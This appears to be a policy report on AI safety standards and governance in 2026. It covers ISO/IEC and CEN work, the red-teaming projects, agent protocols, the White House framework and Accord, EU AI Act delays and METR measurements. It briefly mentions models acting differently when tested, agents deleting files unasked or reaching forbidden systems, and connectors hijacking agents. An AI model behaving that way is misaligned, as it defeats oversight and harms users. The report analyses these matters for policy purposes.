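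ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, by describing how an organisation can identify risks, analyse them, compare them with its own criteria and decide what to do. Its annexes list objectives and sources of risk particular to AI. A developer could use the standard to consider whether its model might help someone attack a hospital's network, but would still have to choose how much of that risk to accept.

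ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation has to define which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures for particular risks. The organisation selects the ones it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

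SC 42 prepared this standard with unusual care, which was sensible because companies would pay for audits against it. It set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020, and approved a project plan in October 2020.

#### What a certificate covers

An outside certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 to set requirements for these bodies. Governments can also support the certification market. EnterpriseSG, Singapore's enterprise agency, leads a programme to accredit certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001.

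One control in the annex requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify the criteria for using those measures. Suppose a developer documents a procedure in which it asks its model 50 questions about hacking before each release, and releases the model if the model refuses at least 45. The auditor can check that the procedure exists, that staff ran it and recorded the results, and that managers followed the release rule. If so, the developer has good evidence that it meets the control.

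A model that refuses all 50 test questions may still answer a fifty-first, or the same 50 if somebody rephrases them. A good auditor might ask whether 50 questions are enough for the risk that the developer identified, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark to decide this. A developer with a much safer model but no written procedure would fail the control that requires one. The certificate therefore attests to how the organisation works, and a customer would be wrong to read it as a safety rating for a model.

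The certificate also covers only the parts of a company named in its scope statement. A company can certify the division that sells a customer-service tool and leave out the one that trains its largest model, so a careful buyer reads the scope statement first.

Certification still has some value for safety, because an organisation that has to record its tests and investigate its failures is more likely to notice a problem, and investigators can examine its records after an accident. But certification leaves little room for researchers' technical findings, because almost any documented test can satisfy the requirement.

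SC 42 has started work that could support the assessment of AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems, was at the enquiry stage in June 2026. Voting on proposal 26741, which is for describing an AI system as the object of an assessment, closed on 16 July. Certifying a model's resistance to misuse would still require a test and a threshold, which neither document's title mentions.

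### Projects closest to frontier safety

The table shows the stage of the most relevant projects on 22 June 2026.

| Project | Subject | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical Specification | Published, November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Technical Specification | 50.00: final text registered for approval |
| 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Technical Specification | 20.00: project registered |
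| 42119-8 | Quality assessment of text-to-text generative AI, including red-teaming | Technical Specification | 20.00: project registered |
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Technical Specification | 30.20: committee draft out for comment |
| 25570 | Reliability assessment | Technical Specification | 20.20: working draft under study |
| 25870 | Data elements for incident reports | International Standard | 20.00: project registered |

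A project at stage 20.00 may have anything from an empty file to a nearly complete draft. ISO adds that a working group has prepared a draft of 42119-8.

None of these projects seems to have moved to the committee draft stage in July 2026. ISO's bulletin for that month lists only one SC 42 document at that stage, a new edition of a Technical Report on AI use cases, which is a collection of examples and so much easier to agree on than a test.

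The published part of the testing series, 42119-2, was originally numbered 12831. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* dates its pre-draft stage to 7 January 2022. Countries voted on the final draft from 9 June to 4 August 2025, according to its cover page (ISO/IEC, 2025). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025), a sales page for that draft, repeats the 2022 project's scope description, although language models had transformed the field in between.

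That scope was broad enough to still apply after the change. The document explains how to apply the 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI. It describes which established techniques fit each stage of an AI system's life and how to choose them according to risk. This should help a company whose testers know ordinary software, but it is less likely to help a frontier laboratory find out whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test. The finished text costs 159 Swiss francs, according to ISO (2025), and the final draft had 34 pages.

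Work on 42119-3 has gone less smoothly. In November 2025, ETUC described it as close to publication. Seven months later, ISO listed the draft as 42119-3.2. The ".2" marks a second version at the same stage, so the committee probably had to revise the text and seek approval again.

Project 25568 is further along than either red-teaming project. It will offer guidance on the risks of generative AI, and its title is broad enough to cover both the misuse of powerful models and false or offensive output. It is not yet public which of these the experts emphasise. NIST contributes to the project, so it can propose ideas from its Generative AI Profile.

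Reliability, the subject of 25570, usually means that a system does what it should under stated conditions for a stated time. An agent that gets one routine payment in 100 wrong has a reliability problem. A good score under 25570 would be little evidence that a model is hard to misuse, because a model that gives criminals accurate instructions every time may still count as reliable.

The scope of the incident project, 25870, may have narrowed. ETUC called it a reporting framework in November 2025, but ISO's title now covers only data elements, the individual fields in a report. A framework could also have described who should report and when. Standard fields are still useful because two databases can combine their records only if both store details such as the type of system and the harm in a compatible way. Researchers who study near-misses will particularly want to know whether the format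 can record an event that caused no harm.

Other SC 42 work touches on safety less directly. A project on measuring uncertainty in AI systems, 25223, is at stage 20.00, and an enquiry vote has closed on statistical methods for assessing how robust neural networks are. SC 42 also published ISO/IEC 6254, on explainability and interpretability, in 2025, although NIST puts that topic in its lowest tier of readiness. Publication is consistent with that rating because the document covers objectives and approaches, and a committee can describe approaches without deciding that any of them works well enough to certify a model.

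None of the 49 project titles mentions dangerous capabilities, deception or sabotage by AI systems. Experts could cover these subjects under red-teaming or generative AI risks, but a researcher who works on them would have to argue for including them in a project with a wider purpose.

### Red-teaming from the 2022 papers to the ISO drafts

Red-teaming is the best example for tracing how a research method enters SC 42, because it has recognisable origins in language model research and SC 42 has two projects dedicated to it.

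In February 2022, Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. That August, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had people attack models of three sizes and four kinds. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. The team released nearly 39,000 of the attacks for others to study.

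Both papers described a method and reported how many attacks the researchers had tried, on which models, and how often the attacks had worked.

NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers the method in more general terms, describing red-teaming by members of the public, by experts, and by people working together with AI. The last of these resembles what Perez and colleagues did, but that is weak evidence of a direct link, since AI companies were widely using automated attacks by then. In the same month, NIST listed red-teaming among the parts of AI testing that needed more research before standardisation.

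SC 42 went ahead nine months later, registering 42119-7 on 15 April 2025, according to the page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The project covers terminology, choosing risks and attack routes, planning and running exercises, reporting findings, and fitting red-teaming into a system's life cycle. It applies to all types of AI. The only outside source cited in its published scope is the 29119 series on software testing, so the scope doesn't connect the project to the 2022 papers or NIST.

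The origins of 42119-8 are better documented. Singapore proposed it and says it builds on the country's testing tools, including the AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. Singapore announced the project as new in April 2026, although ETUC had listed it as under development in November 2025.

The proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* refers to the practice of AI safety institutes and to system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. It mentions Japan's October 2024 red-teaming guide and joint tests by the international network of safety institutes in November 2024 and February 2025. It does not cite the 2022 papers or a NIST guideline.

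| Date | Event | Documented connection |
|---|---|---|
| February and August 2022 | Research papers | The starting point |
| July 2024 | NIST's Generative AI Profile | Similar methods, which do not prove a direct link |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Japan's guide and the joint tests | Cited in the proposal for 42119-8 |
| 15 April 2025 | SC 42 registers 42119-7 | The scope names only software-testing standards |
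| By November 2025 | 42119-8 under development | Singapore's tools and safety institutes' practice |
| March 2026 | NIST lists the 42119 series among its contributions | NIST takes part, but its wording is not public |

The best-supported route therefore runs from the practice of companies and safety institutes, through Singapore, to SC 42. NIST may have had more influence through people than through publications. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, took part in the joint test of November 2024, and NIST's experts now contribute to the series. Because working drafts are confidential, outsiders can't tell which sentences came from NIST's experts.

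The proposal for 42119-8 keeps the basic idea of the two papers. It describes red-teaming as an adversarial process that draws on the ingenuity of people and models to find weaknesses, which would fit either paper. The aim of making results comparable also remains, and Singapore and BSI both give it as a main reason for the project.

According to BSI, 42119-8 will set out objectives and concerns to cover, but no quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. This could undermine the comparability that the project is meant to provide, because a company could say it had red-teamed its model and found nothing after either 30 attempts or 300. If the attempts are independent and all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 10% for 30 attempts and 1% for 300.

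There is a reasonable argument for leaving out a minimum number of prompts. Three hundred careless prompts may reveal less than 30 from an expert, and a fixed minimum would encourage companies to run the easiest prompts that count. The minimum would also need to change as models improve.

42119-8 is narrower than red-teaming as security specialists understand it. It covers attacks through prompts but leaves out data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (trying to recover that data from the model). It also covers only systems that take in text and produce text, so an agent that runs code or moves money falls partly outside it. The more general 42119-7 could fill these gaps, since it applies to every type of system and includes the choice of attack routes, but general guidance tends to contain less detail about any one route.

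DIN's page still listed 42119-7 as an approved work item in late August 2026. The project's limit date is April 2027 if it is on a 24-month schedule, or April 2028 if it is on a 36-month one. JWG 2 can still change both texts fairly easily. If its experts required testers to report how much effort they made, they would restore much of what made the 2022 results informative without committing SC 42 to a number that might soon be wrong.

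## Voluntary rules and protocols made outside the formal committees

JWG 2 may need until 2027 or 2028 to finish its red-teaming text. Companies that build, buy and connect AI agents want rules sooner, so many of them agree on rules in open-source projects, in industry consortia or, during 2026, at the White House.

| Route | Who may take part | Who approves | How fast | Can it become a formal standard? |
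|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent protocol | Anyone can propose changes | The project's maintainers | A company can publish one alone | Yes, if a standards body takes it up |
| MLCommons safety benchmark | Companies, universities, individual researchers | MLCommons | A little over a year | The method could; the secret questions could not |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Member companies and experts they consult | The Forum | Usually months | Only as material for a committee |
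| Adoption by JTC 1 | The outside group first, then national bodies | National bodies | Skips the early ISO stages | Yes, that is its purpose |
| White House testing framework | The administration and companies it consulted | The administration | 60 days | Not while it is secret |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the president | Those who signed | Signed at one meeting | It is more likely to become law |

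### Protocols for AI agents

An agent protocol is a set of message formats and rules that lets an AI agent use outside software or work with another agent. Anthropic published the best known, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. For example, the maker of a calendar program can write one MCP connector, and every agent that supports the protocol can then read the calendar. In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

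Makers of AI agents have the same commercial reason to agree on protocols as makers of Wi-Fi equipment, because their products need to work with those of other companies. Anyone can publicly propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. The maintainers published four versions between November 2024 and November 2025.

The first version had no common way for a remote service to check what an agent was authorised to do. The maintainers added one in March 2025, when a formal committee might still have been discussing its first draft, but developers had already built connectors without it.

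The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that software ask the user before an agent runs a tool, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce this. A company's software can therefore exchange correct MCP messages while its agent deletes files without asking anyone. Conformity to a protocol is useful mostly as evidence that two programs can communicate, and it is little evidence of how the agent behaves.

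### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, partly to influence such protocols. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars of the work: industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

Under the standards pillar, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing work before it writes guidelines. For protocols, NIST looks for barriers to agents working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects. The research includes ways to verify agents' identities and security evaluations that protocol designers and customers could use.

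The protocol work is the most unusual part for a standards agency. NIST has no vote among MCP's maintainers, so it has to persuade them with evidence. If its laboratory showed that a malicious connector could take over an agent, the maintainers could fix the protocol within months without needing any country's approval.

The public could comment on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. A bank that won't buy agents because they are unreliable would have a lot to contribute, but people harmed by someone else's agent fit less obviously into a discussion about adoption.

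Finished texts are harder to credit to the initiative. At the launch, NIST promised research and guidelines in the following months. The most concrete federal guidance on agents since then is probably the incident practices from October 2026, but NIST's work on incidents began before the initiative. The initiative therefore looks more like a programme of research and consultation than a body that approves standards.

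### Benchmarks and reports from industry groups

MLCommons began work on a safety benchmark in October 2023 and released it as AILuminate version 1.0 in December 2024. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard in a chatbot's answers, including help with violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes about 12,000 practice prompts and keeps a similar number secret for official tests, so developers cannot train their models on the exact questions.

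Most of the grades depend on how a model compares with reference models that anyone can obtain. Suppose the reference models give unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts. A model that does so for 0.8% gets "Very Good", because its rate is less than half of theirs. If MLCommons later switches to better reference models with a rate of 1%, the same model gets only "Good". The pass mark can rise as the technology improves, without anyone renegotiating the numbers. But a "Good" grade means only that a model is about as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough for use in a hospital.

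Version 1.0 tests only single questions and answers, so a company can learn little from it about whether an agent will break into a server. An ISO committee that adopted the method would have to decide who may hold the secret prompts and who pays.

Only companies that develop frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities. An independent laboratory may advise the Forum without having a say in what it approves.

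Confidentiality is a decent reason to keep the group small when members share raw findings, but not to deny outsiders a vote on a general method for capability tests. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that has just found a way around its own safeguards may tell five competitors in confidence, but it would be reckless to tell an open committee.

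### How JTC 1 adopts an outside specification

JTC 1 has a procedure for turning such outside texts into ISO/IEC standards. An organisation first asks JTC 1 to recognise it as a submitter of "publicly available specifications". JTC 1 reviews how the organisation works, including how open it is, how it handles patents and how it will maintain its texts. Once recognised, the organisation can submit a finished specification and explain why it should become an international standard.

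The text goes straight to the enquiry vote, where it needs the same majorities as a draft from SC 42. This saves the proposal and drafting stages, but national experts first see the text when its authors consider it finished. They can still comment and vote no.

SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 through this short procedure in 2021, ten years after the community behind it published the first version.

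In 2024, SPDX 3.0 added fields for AI models and datasets, including how a developer trained a model, its known limitations and a rating of its safety risk. These fields are not in the 2021 ISO text, and they let a developer enter a risk rating without specifying a test to justify it. SPDX shows how a documentation format can become an ISO standard, but it is weak evidence that a safety test could too, because countries are likely to disagree more about a test.

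If a group such as MLCommons took its method through JTC 1, the federal preference for consensus standards would cover the method. The group would give up some freedom, because other countries could ask for changes before they approved the text.

### The White House framework for testing frontier models

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 led to a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary.

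Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the order, which had a much longer review period, because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that in early July the administration was still negotiating with the companies under review over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

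Four weeks later, nobody outside the talks knew how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models, or whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The administration met its 1 August deadline, but outsiders still could not answer these questions because it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

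By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) added that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A large company that knows which hacking tasks the government will use can run similar tasks months before release and fix the problems it finds. A smaller developer that has not seen the framework may learn the requirements only when its model is finished.

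OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review took place. Altman's remark is some evidence that the framework works for a developer, but it gives customers no information about Astra.

The framework apparently had not been published by the beginning of December 2026. The administration may be right to keep individual hacking tasks secret, for the same reason that MLCommons hides half its prompts. It could still publish the definition of a frontier model, the steps of the review and the rules for handling results, none of which would help a developer train for the test.

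### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology executives attended the lunch that produced it.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

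An audit under the Accord, like one against ISO/IEC 42001, checks a company's controls more than its models, but the Accord gives the auditor no comparable list of requirements. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which test methods to use and whether anybody publishes the results. The Accord also has no penalties, and no agency supervises it.

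Evaluators are already affected by this lack of rules. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators who face possible conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access and payment has a reason to avoid a harsh report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to make meaningful outside the exact settings of a test. Even an honest auditor could therefore approve a company's controls and be wrong about how its agents will behave with customers.

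#### Steps since September

The government created a task force in October to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

Members of the task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

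| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for those auditors to check. Some may already have suitable internal rules, and an experienced auditor could help write better ones, but a firm that helps write a standard is in a poor position to judge it later. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own, which would make the audits hard to compare.

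These minimum standards are the part of the Accord most likely to produce a technical text. The signatories also promised to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If they publish something, INCITS/AI or a recognised submitter could propose it to JTC 1.

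Legislation looks like a shorter path. The signatories wrote that turning their steps into law may make sense over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A law that required audits would still need a document defining a good audit, so it could increase demand for a formal standard.

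Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The 2026 signatories went further by agreeing to dates for specific steps.

### Why these texts are not consensus standards

Companies follow all of these texts voluntarily, but OMB's definition of a "voluntary consensus standard" also requires openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The two White House texts fall well short of these requirements. The framework is not public, so outsiders cannot comment on it. The Accord's six signatories are five frontier model developers and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for those models, so hospitals, insurers and independent evaluators have no part in the decision.

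Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the signing that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He meant this as reassurance, but such unity would be a problem for a committee that needs a balance of interests.

All six signatories agreed, but consensus as OMB defines it requires a fair hearing for objections. Six companies that invite nobody else can all agree without ever hearing a serious objection.

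MCP and AILuminate come closer to being voluntary consensus standards. Outsiders can propose changes to MCP and read the discussion, and academics helped write AILuminate. A consortium could qualify as a consensus body if it had balanced membership and a working appeals process. Until it does, its specification is an ordinary private standard, which an agency may still choose.

The attributes also matter for antitrust law. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that follows them and notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. This protection covers the body, not the participating companies. Competitors who meet privately to set standards have no such body. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination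 to slow AI development.

### Speed and access against closed membership

The case for these routes is partly their speed. The administration finished its testing framework in 60 days, within weeks of real break-ins by AI agents. That is less than the 12 weeks countries normally get just to vote on an enquiry draft. Policy texts can also go out of date during negotiations. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's AI principles obsolete, although he also blamed a lack of consensus, which faster drafting would not have fixed.

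The better argument for working outside the formal committees is that developers can show the government a frontier model in confidence before release, which they could hardly do in a public committee. The government can then learn about the model's hacking capabilities before criminals can use them, even if the framework never becomes a standard.

However, the same companies also decide much of what counts as safe. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His warning was about regulation, but a secret test seen mainly by large companies could have a similar effect. Baker Botts also reports doubts about how strict and clear the Accord's controls are, and notes that the controls do not appear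 to cover the wider industry.

People who object have nowhere to take a complaint. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the testing framework, but the Center has no right to the procedural appeal that a member of a consensus body would have if it could not see a draft. The White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment.

The signatories can also change their own rules. If one of the six companies learned from its auditor in 2027 that its agents often reach systems they should not, it could improve its monitoring or rewrite the minimum internal standard so that the existing monitoring passes. Its board committee might object, but the Accord does not require the company to show either version of the standard to anyone outside.

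## How long the pipeline takes compared with frontier AI

The White House took 60 days to finish its framework for testing frontier models. NIST and the formal committees spent between 9 and 46 months on each document in this table, one of which is still a draft.

| Document | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months | Kind of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | 1 January 2021, the Act of Congress takes effect | 26 January 2023, final text | 25 | Mandate |
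| Generative AI Profile | 30 October 2023, President Biden's order | 26 July 2024, final text | 9 | Mandate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | October 2020, SC 42 approves the project plan | December 2023, publication | 38 | Project |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | 7 January 2022, pre-draft stage | November 2025, publication | 46 | Project |
| Documentation zero draft | 25 March 2025, NIST launches the pilot | July 2026, first public draft | 16 so far | NIST's own decision |
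| Incident practices | July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan | 16 October 2026, version 1.0 | 15 | Mandate |
| EN 18286:2026 | May 2023, the European Commission's request | 14 October 2026, citation in the Official Journal | 41 | Mandate |

These organisations cannot be ranked by speed from the number of months each took, because the counts start at different events. Some start when a legislature or government asks for a document, sometimes before anyone has thought about its contents. Others start when a project begins, which leaves out the time a committee spent deciding whether to have one.

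The choice of starting point can change these durations a lot. The incident practices took 5 months if counted from NIST's May workshop, rather than 15 from the Action Plan. ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months if counted from the day SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject. The end points also differ, since EN 18286 had legal effect by the end of the period measured, whereas the zero draft had not reached a committee. If SC 42 accepted the zero draft in early 2027 on a 36-month schedule, ISO would publish the standard in early 2030, about five years after NIST launched the pilot.

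None of the seven clocks starts at research, although a safety researcher would care most about one that did. Red-teaming gives a rough idea of how long that clock would run. Perez and colleagues published their paper in February 2022, and SC 42 registered its general red-teaming project 38 months later. If the committee meets its limit date, the total will be 62 months on the shorter schedule and 74 on the longer one. No document connects the paper to the project, so this is only the time between two appearances of the same idea. Research can reach guidance much faster. NIST used RAND's 2024 experiment on biological attacks in a profile published that July.

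### The European law that waited for standards

In the European Union, a late standard can delay a law. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. A provider may comply without a harmonised standard, but it must then work out for itself what the requirements mean, such as what counts as adequate robustness, and persuade the authorities that it is right.

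CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and the Commission sent them its request in May 2023. The AI Act was still more than a year from becoming law, so the experts began writing requirements for a text that legislators could still change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists April 2025 as the deadline for the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and they also missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June 2025. Even EN 18286, the first of the standards to be finished, did not go out for enquiry until October 2025.

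That month the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experienced members finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC reported that a draft that won its enquiry vote could also skip the usual second vote. Several committee members objected that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

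The rush also delayed work on other subjects. On 30 September the technical board had stopped registering AI proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the responsible working group had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. A European researcher with a new safety test could not have started a JTC 21 project on it that winter unless the test fit the request.

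The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but by July the Commission had not cited a single standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. It appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the deadline. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

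Late standards were only part of the reason. In the recitals, where EU legislators explain a law, they also blamed missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. But they named standards first and accepted that starting on time would raise companies' costs unjustifiably.

The Commission originally proposed to link the dates to the availability of standards or other support, as a copy of the proposal published by the Austrian Parliament shows. That would have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to slow down the committee. The final law removes that incentive by setting fixed dates, but providers may have to comply in December 2027 without all the standards they were promised.

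EN 18286 passed its last vote in June 2026, according to the project record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers quality management.

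EN 18286 deals with how a provider organises its work. The October 2025 draft had clauses on documentation, verification and validation, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and an annex matching them to ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect by announcing that "This standard changes everything". A provider that follows it still has no harmonised standard specifying how accurate its system has to be or which attacks the system has to withstand. JTC 21 was still working on the rest of the requested standards in October 2026.

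By then, the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier language models. It refers companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The proposal to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026, eight days before it cited EN 18286, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. It wants to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. The change would apply to standards the Commission requests, about 3,650 of the 27,000 in force, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026).

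The six-year figure comes from the Commission's evaluation, which found an average of 6.1 years between the start of work on a request and citation. Participants in a European Parliament committee in March 2026 spoke of eight years. CEN and CENELEC disputed that figure in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), but agreed that the actual time was too long.

The Commission hopes to save the two years in several ways. It would set clearer and shorter deadlines. It would also clarify when it may fall back on "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when no suitable standard is ready. The Brussels Times lists three further changes:

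- companies could use a committee's interim texts as support when they show conformity
- the Commission could make wider use of specifications from outside the official bodies
- other standards organisations could contribute if a need is urgent or highly specialised

Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal also includes performance indicators and a digital platform for following each project in real time, and that the Commission expects companies to save €300 million a year. The Commission would also be free to depart from international standards, although following them would remain the normal practice. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

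Even at the new average, standards would have missed the AI Act's timetable. EN 18286, JTC 21's first standard, took about 3.4 years from the Commission's request to citation and was 18 months late. That was still fairly quick for a harmonised standard, which in 2024 typically took at least 4.3 years after a request.

### A comparison with METR's measurements

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026.

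The horizon grew about 274-fold in 36 months, from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours. That is roughly eight doublings, or one every 4.4 months on average, and the pace was faster if the true value was above 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even with a 20% error, the horizon would still have grown more than 200-fold.

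If a project lasts T months and the horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows during the project by a factor of

2^(T/D)

METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 had a doubling time of about seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives about four months for recent models, though this figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

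| Length of project | Growth if D = 7 | Growth if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (Generative AI Profile) | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 15 months (incident practices) | 4.4-fold | 13-fold |
| 36 months (ISO's longest schedule) | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 48 months (the Commission's target) | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 73 months (the European average) | about 1,400-fold | over 300,000-fold |

The last rows mainly show how soon the formula gives results that the evidence can't support. Nobody knows whether the horizon will keep doubling at one rate for six years, and over that period a small difference in D has a huge effect. METR's estimated doubling time since 2024, 89 days, would give about 5,000-fold growth in 36 months. METR measured growth of at least 274-fold in the first 36 months after GPT-4, which is between the table's two estimates.

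A 35-fold longer horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work with clear goals, does not make a model 35 times as dangerous or a standard 35 times as obsolete. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for a job where one failure would do serious damage. The horizon also does not measure honesty, resistance to jailbreaks or knowledge of pathogens. A model could improve at long programming tasks without becoming harder to control, although a failure of control would probably matter more if the model could work alone for two days.

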